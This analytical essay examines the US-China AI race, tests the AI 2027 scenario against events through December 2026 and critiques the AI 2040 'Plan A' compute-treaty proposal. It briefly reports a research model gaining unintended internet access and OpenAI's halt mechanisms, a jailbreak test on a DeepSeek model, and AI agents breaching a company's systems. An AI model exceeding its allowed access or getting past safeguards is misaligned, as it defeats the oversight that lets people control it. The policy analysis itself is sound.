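An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the logic of mutual assured destruction fails when the first country to build AGI takes everything. Each side would then rather launch an unsafe system than let the other go first. The article calls the present a "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology could be ruinous but fear the other side's success more.

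The two-by-two game can be used to calculate how large that region is. Racing alone was worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. If the 4 is replaced with a prize W, a state that expects its rival to hold back will still race if W(1 − p) is more than 3, which means p is below 1 − 3/W.

| Value of winning alone (W) | A state races against a restrained rival if the chance of losing control is below |
|---|---|
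| 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 30 | 90% |

A big enough prize therefore makes the safer of the game's two stable outcomes unstable, even when disaster is the most likely result. Some officials already reason this way about less capable systems. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that moving too slowly on military AI was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

This all depends on the size of W, and so on the disputed question of whether a lead is decisive. One reason it might not be is nuclear weapons. Many of China's are not networked, as Arbel and Tokson point out, and it is far from clear that even radically advanced AI could disable them. As long as it can't, a country that has lost the AI race can still destroy the winner. AI 2027 is consistent with this constraint for most of its length. The undersea drones that threaten submarines appear only in 2028, after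 both sides have superintelligence.

Yet a country whose arsenal is safe today but may not be in two years has a reason to act soon. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. An overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

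The Lowy article goes too far in treating MAD as already finished, since an outright attack would still bring nuclear retaliation. But MAD never stopped either superpower from building more weapons, and there is little reason to expect it to stop anyone from building AI. MAIM is a proposal to deter AI development itself by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

### Does the story encourage the race?

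Arbel and Tokson suspect that the AI race is a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. In their account, American officials spend more because they think China is racing, and this creates a security dilemma in which China sees the spending as a threat and increases its own.

AI 2027 reached the top of the US government within two months. In May 2025 Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI development if it had to. Vance, who had read the scenario, said he didn't know. He said China might carry on, and then Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Much the same worry drives the Oversight Committee's vote in October 2027 in the scenario. Vance may not have got it from there, since Sam Altman had made a version of the argument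 to the Senate two years before. The safest conclusion is that reading a vivid account of where racing leads did not, by itself, make Vance more willing to stop.

Chinese critics saw an American proposal to slow AI development as another move in the race. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development and, in the same essay, for tighter limits on China's access to chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described this as proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

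The AI Futures Project replies that AI 2027 was a prediction and that it recommends neither ending. The project's later work supports this. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the project, argues that America should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. America should resume only if talks fail and Beijing seems determined to race regardless. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo and the more sceptical researcher Ege Erdil agreed that Americans should stop antagonising China if they may need a treaty with it.

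Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, wants to keep open a "Plan C", in which safety-minded companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can and use the time to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, says that this is in practice "basically the exact same thing" as the openly nationalist case for racing, since in both the good side must get there first. Alexander offers the plan as a fallback in a bad situation, but a Chinese official might not see the difference.

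The reply shows that AI 2027 does not advocate a race. It does not establish what effect the scenario has, because readers can accept the scenario's account of China and ignore its warning about AI.

### The case for keeping a lead

Many Americans think that the race is real and that losing it would be the greater danger. Beall (2025) told a House committee that Chinese military researchers now buy and steal American technology in a way that would have been "unthinkable during the Cold War", and called on America to "dominate". President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*).

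Amodei's version deserves more attention because it starts from the danger of the technology. He wants to slow AI down and thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But in a passage that Bauschard quotes, he calls a Chinese lead a "grave danger". He argues that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if those projects avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks American companies should slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, though he supports talks with China on safety.

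Anthropic's policy paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also reports that one DeepSeek model, when tested with a common method of bypassing safeguards, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The paper warns that a neck-and-neck race would push both sides to cut corners. It argues that tighter controls on chips and copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but acknowledges that the competition has no finish line. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would gain commercially from the policies it recommends, so its argument needs checking, though the conflict of interest alone is no reason to dismiss it.

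Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it must lead in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers, and a better benchmark score doesn't give a country the capacity to build drones. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for fearing that AI will escape human control and then assuming that it will obey Beijing. This is a little unfair, because Amodei mentions the risk that Chinese projects will lose control of their AI before he discusses drones.

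The larger difficulty is that the lead may be too short. Amodei wants a year or two, but Anthropic estimates that the present lead is "at least several months". In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain uses up its two-month lead before it has an aligned AI.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, so counting the months of its lead is the wrong approach. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and America has 9. If China spends half of its compute on research and an American project matches that amount, America has 8.5 units left to run AI and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. America could then slow its research and still run far more AI workers and defenders. Parrack adds that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models, and recommends using the time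 to improve security.

Lifland doubts that America's lead over China would give it enough time to make superintelligence safe. He expects that doing so with high confidence will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, so he thinks some agreement with China is probably unavoidable. Anthropic believes that talks will go best when America has a large lead. In AI 2027, though, even a two-month lead makes the White House want to extend it rather than negotiate a treaty.

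## What has happened since April 2025, and the authors' 2026 treaty plan

Most of the race in *AI 2027* takes place in 2027, so events up to December 2026 can test only the opening of the story, but they give some idea of whether governments and companies are behaving as the later chapters require.

### Pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, divided the actual progress on each measure by the progress the scenario had forecast. In February they put the overall pace at about 65% of the forecast, and in July a preliminary update raised it to about 75%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix real software bugs, the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at roughly $20 billion, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Weighting every prediction equally, instead of grouping them by category, gave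 a February mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that method a worse guide.

At 75% of the forecast pace, the 20 months since publication cover 15 months of the scenario, so December 2026 corresponds to its July 2026. In the scenario, China decides to join the race in mid-2026, so that decision would be due about now, and the theft of Agent-2 would happen around September 2027. The progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which happens within 2027 in the scenario, would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. These dates do not account for the acceleration that Amodei reported from the summer of 2026. Political events may also not follow the pace of technology, so the table uses the scenario's original dates.

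| Prediction | Date in the story | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | Mid-2026 | Probably somewhat less |
| Chinese companies start pooling their research | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it |
| The Pentagon contracts with the leading AI company | Late 2026 | Came early, with four companies |
| China steals a leading model's weights | February 2027 | Not due; no public case |
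| Staff at the leading company need security clearances | May 2027 | Not due |

### Chips and Chinese companies

Nobody publishes a full count of the world's AI chips. Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China. On that estimate, if America has 70% to 80% of the world's total, China has 8% or 9%. The AI Futures Project's newer work also assumes that China has 8%, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of that work by Tom Davidson.

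American chip policy has been less steady than in the scenario. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some AI chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of the more capable H200 (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s (AI Frontiers, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*). An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so those orders alone, if all were delivered, would exceed the 1.5 million H100 equivalents that China adds in the scenario's year to mid-2026. But by November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

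Chip smuggling does happen, but its scale is hard to establish. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or about 1% of the 450,000 smuggled in over a year in the scenario, though a single prosecution is little evidence of the total.

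Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in overseas datacentres without importing any. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in datacentres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all this access, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, the scenario was right to make compute China's main weakness.

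The scenario's other prediction about China, that the government would gather its AI researchers at a secure site, looks less accurate so far. Moonshot and Alibaba still release competing models. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and by early December the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* A government that was moving its researchers to a secure site would be unlikely to let them publish their best work. Beijing could still change course, and if events are moving at three-quarters of the scenario's pace, the prediction is only just overdue.

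### Theft and state control

No theft of a leading model's weights has become public, but it isn't clear that good security is the reason. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026), the startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, though the agents did not reach model weights.

The large-scale copying that Anthropic has documented is distillation. Someone who steals a model's weights has the original model immediately. A company that distils the model must supply its own model and computing power, and gets only an imitation of the behaviour it asked about. In the scenario, distillation would help DeepCent keep up, but it would not give DeepCent Agent-2 within a day.

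In the scenario, the Pentagon starts contracting with OpenBrain in late 2026. The real Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Relations then became more strained than they are at this stage of the scenario. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's.

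In October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026). Two months later the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, announced restricted access to the findings but no pause.

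In the scenario, Washington mostly leaves OpenBrain alone until the theft, then tightens security to protect the American lead. The real government has intervened sooner, sometimes in ways that held American companies back. This suggests that fear of China does not always override other concerns.

### Moves towards restraint

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

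Nothing like this happens in the scenario before the committee vote. But an 11-day pause sacrifices little progress while AI research moves at roughly its present speed. In the scenario's August 2027, when OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 25, the same pause would sacrifice nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, as Parekh reports. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this with perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity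 misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Cold War negotiators had an easier task because both sides agreed on what a missile silo was.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After a summit in Washington that month, the two countries announced regular talks and a communication channel for AI incidents, which some people likened to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. The White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation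 On AI* (2026) used "AI".

At their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This extends a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) takes the 2024 agreement as its starting point.

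The two governments in the scenario reach no agreement on AI before 2028, so real diplomacy has moved faster than in the scenario. The announced terms are not yet arms control, because they don't limit anyone's training runs or include a way to check compliance. The United States also tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The original Moscow–Washington hotline was set up in 1963, nine years before the two sides agreed to limit their long-range missiles.

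### How Plan A works

Four of the people behind AI 2027 (Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean) wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* with Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead. Published in July 2026, it is another year-by-year story, about a US-China treaty called Plan A. This one is a recommendation, though the treaty's effects are meant as predictions. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat if that benefits them.

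In 2029 the two governments agree to stop the race. They declare their computing infrastructure and temporarily halt new training runs. They also take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. Customer records and the size of modern datacentres let inspectors find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. Nearly all chips then go to licensed datacentres that the other side can audit.

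The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that checking AI work in datacentres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort and new special-purpose hardware.

Under the treaty plan, AI companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants transparency about "everything but the model weights". The weights stay private because a hidden project could use them to start its own rapid build-up, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards.

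Training resumes in 2030 under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the two countries stop at AIs about as capable as the best humans, keep them in guarded datacentres and set them to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when it would have come without the deal, according to the announcement by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026). *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* points out that even this slower version would be startling to live through, with the economy roughly doubling every year.

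The plan does not call for an indefinite halt, partly because treaties decay. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The other reason is the missing 1.5% of chips. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) estimates that a project with a tenth of the compute takes about six times as long to complete an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself. If that rule holds over larger gaps, a project with 1.5% of the compute would take about 26 years to do what would otherwise take one. Larsen's range of 3.5 to 8 times gives 10 to 44 years. Stolen weights or a better starting point would shorten this.

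### Deterrence without secrecy

The treaty's main deterrent is "mutually assured compute destruction". China puts its new datacentres in Canada and America puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could easily reach them. Chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep running. If the deal collapses, both countries lose their compute, so neither can race ahead with what it built under the treaty.

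As the name suggests, the idea draws on MAD. MAIM also involves threatening datacentres, but Plan A makes the threat part of a treaty and has each side make itself easy to attack. Its inspections extend those of the INF Treaty from missile bases to chip factories and datacentres.

Plan A makes AI designs public, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had inspectors count missiles but kept their warhead designs secret. The treaty controls the hardware, much as nuclear safeguards concentrate on uranium and plutonium because the basic physics of a bomb is no secret. Publishing the designs leaves spies with little to steal except the model weights. It also lets dozens of companies catch up, which is meant to stop any one of them from gaining control of everything.

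### Would either side sign, and would the threat work?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America will need threats as well as offers to get a mutual deal. Plan A largely meets China's condition. China gets the published algorithms, and although America starts with ten times as much compute as China, by 2040 America has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%.

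The same terms make the plan harder for American officials to accept. Davidson would like a version that does more to preserve today's balance, fearing that if the deal broke down, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race that followed. If Salib and Goldstein are right, Beijing would reject that version. An American official who cares mainly about the lead had no reason to accept a mutual pause in the scenario's August 2027, and would find this treaty even worse because it gives most of the lead away.

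Beijing may also not think it needs a deal. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* puts America's AI lead at perhaps eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, from batteries to industrial robots. Kokotajlo concedes in reply that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, or if it did not realise that being a few months behind could be fatal, though America would then have more reason to want one. The Cold War precedent may not help persuade Beijing. When an American visitor there brought up US-Soviet nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart answered that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union", according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*.

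Forethought argues that fear of retaliation, which deters America from striking Moscow under MAD, would discourage China from enforcing the treaty under Plan A. If both countries signed and America cheated, China would have to choose between destroying America's datacentres, which would mean losing its own, and joining the race, which would involve no immediate loss.

The earlier two-by-two game extends to this choice. Racing together is still worth 1 − p to China, where p is the chance of losing control, and a world where both sides have lost their datacentres is worth D. Carrying out the threat is better only if D exceeds 1 − p. If D is 0.6, p must be above 40%. If D falls to 0.3 because the economy has come to depend on AI, p must be above 70%. So the threat becomes less believable as the treaty succeeds, unless evidence of the danger grows.

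A collapse would also do more damage the longer the treaty had lasted. The world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and this growing stock is the "dry tinder" in Davidson's title. Using the AI Futures Project's own estimates, he calculates that an intelligence explosion would go 25 times faster after a breakdown in 2033 and about 600 times faster after one in 2040. At the 2040 speed, an explosion that would have taken a year could be over in a day, before the other side detected it. Davidson would start by freezing chip production and letting software improve slowly, though he is unsure that this is safer. Larsen agrees that this version deserves a full scenario and says it might be easier to enforce.

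Nuclear deterrence also had a clear trigger, since radar could detect a launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether a training method violates an AI treaty. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* says the plan has no way to settle such disputes except by threats, and asks whether it amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that exposed datacentres don't stabilise deterrence as hidden submarines do. An owner who expects to lose them has a reason to act first, even on a false alarm.

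Kokotajlo replies that even a loosely structured deal would be much better than the present situation, and he invites critics to suggest better institutions. This is a fair answer to someone choosing between Plan A and nothing, but it is less likely to satisfy a government that must put a large part of its economy within its rival's reach before it knows the rules.

Inspection on this scale would also reduce citizens' privacy. Monitors would have physical access to nearly all AI computing, so governments could read much of what people ask their AIs. Under the plan, only about 100,000 H100 equivalents, a tiny fraction of the total, would come with a guarantee that no user data is kept. Kokotajlo thinks surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete halt, and says the plan would still work with much more private computing.

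Larsen published a list of unsolved problems the day after the plan came out. His team disagreed about how well hidden projects could do. The story assumes that the two governments can eventually agree on whether the theft of model weights can be prevented, but Larsen does not know how early anyone could tell. He also wants better ways to limit what a hidden project could gain by distilling the legal models. He is especially unsure about American government, including how to design a regulator that the companies cannot capture. The plan predicts "strong opposition" from the leading AI companies (quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*), but the story assumes that America chooses well despite it.
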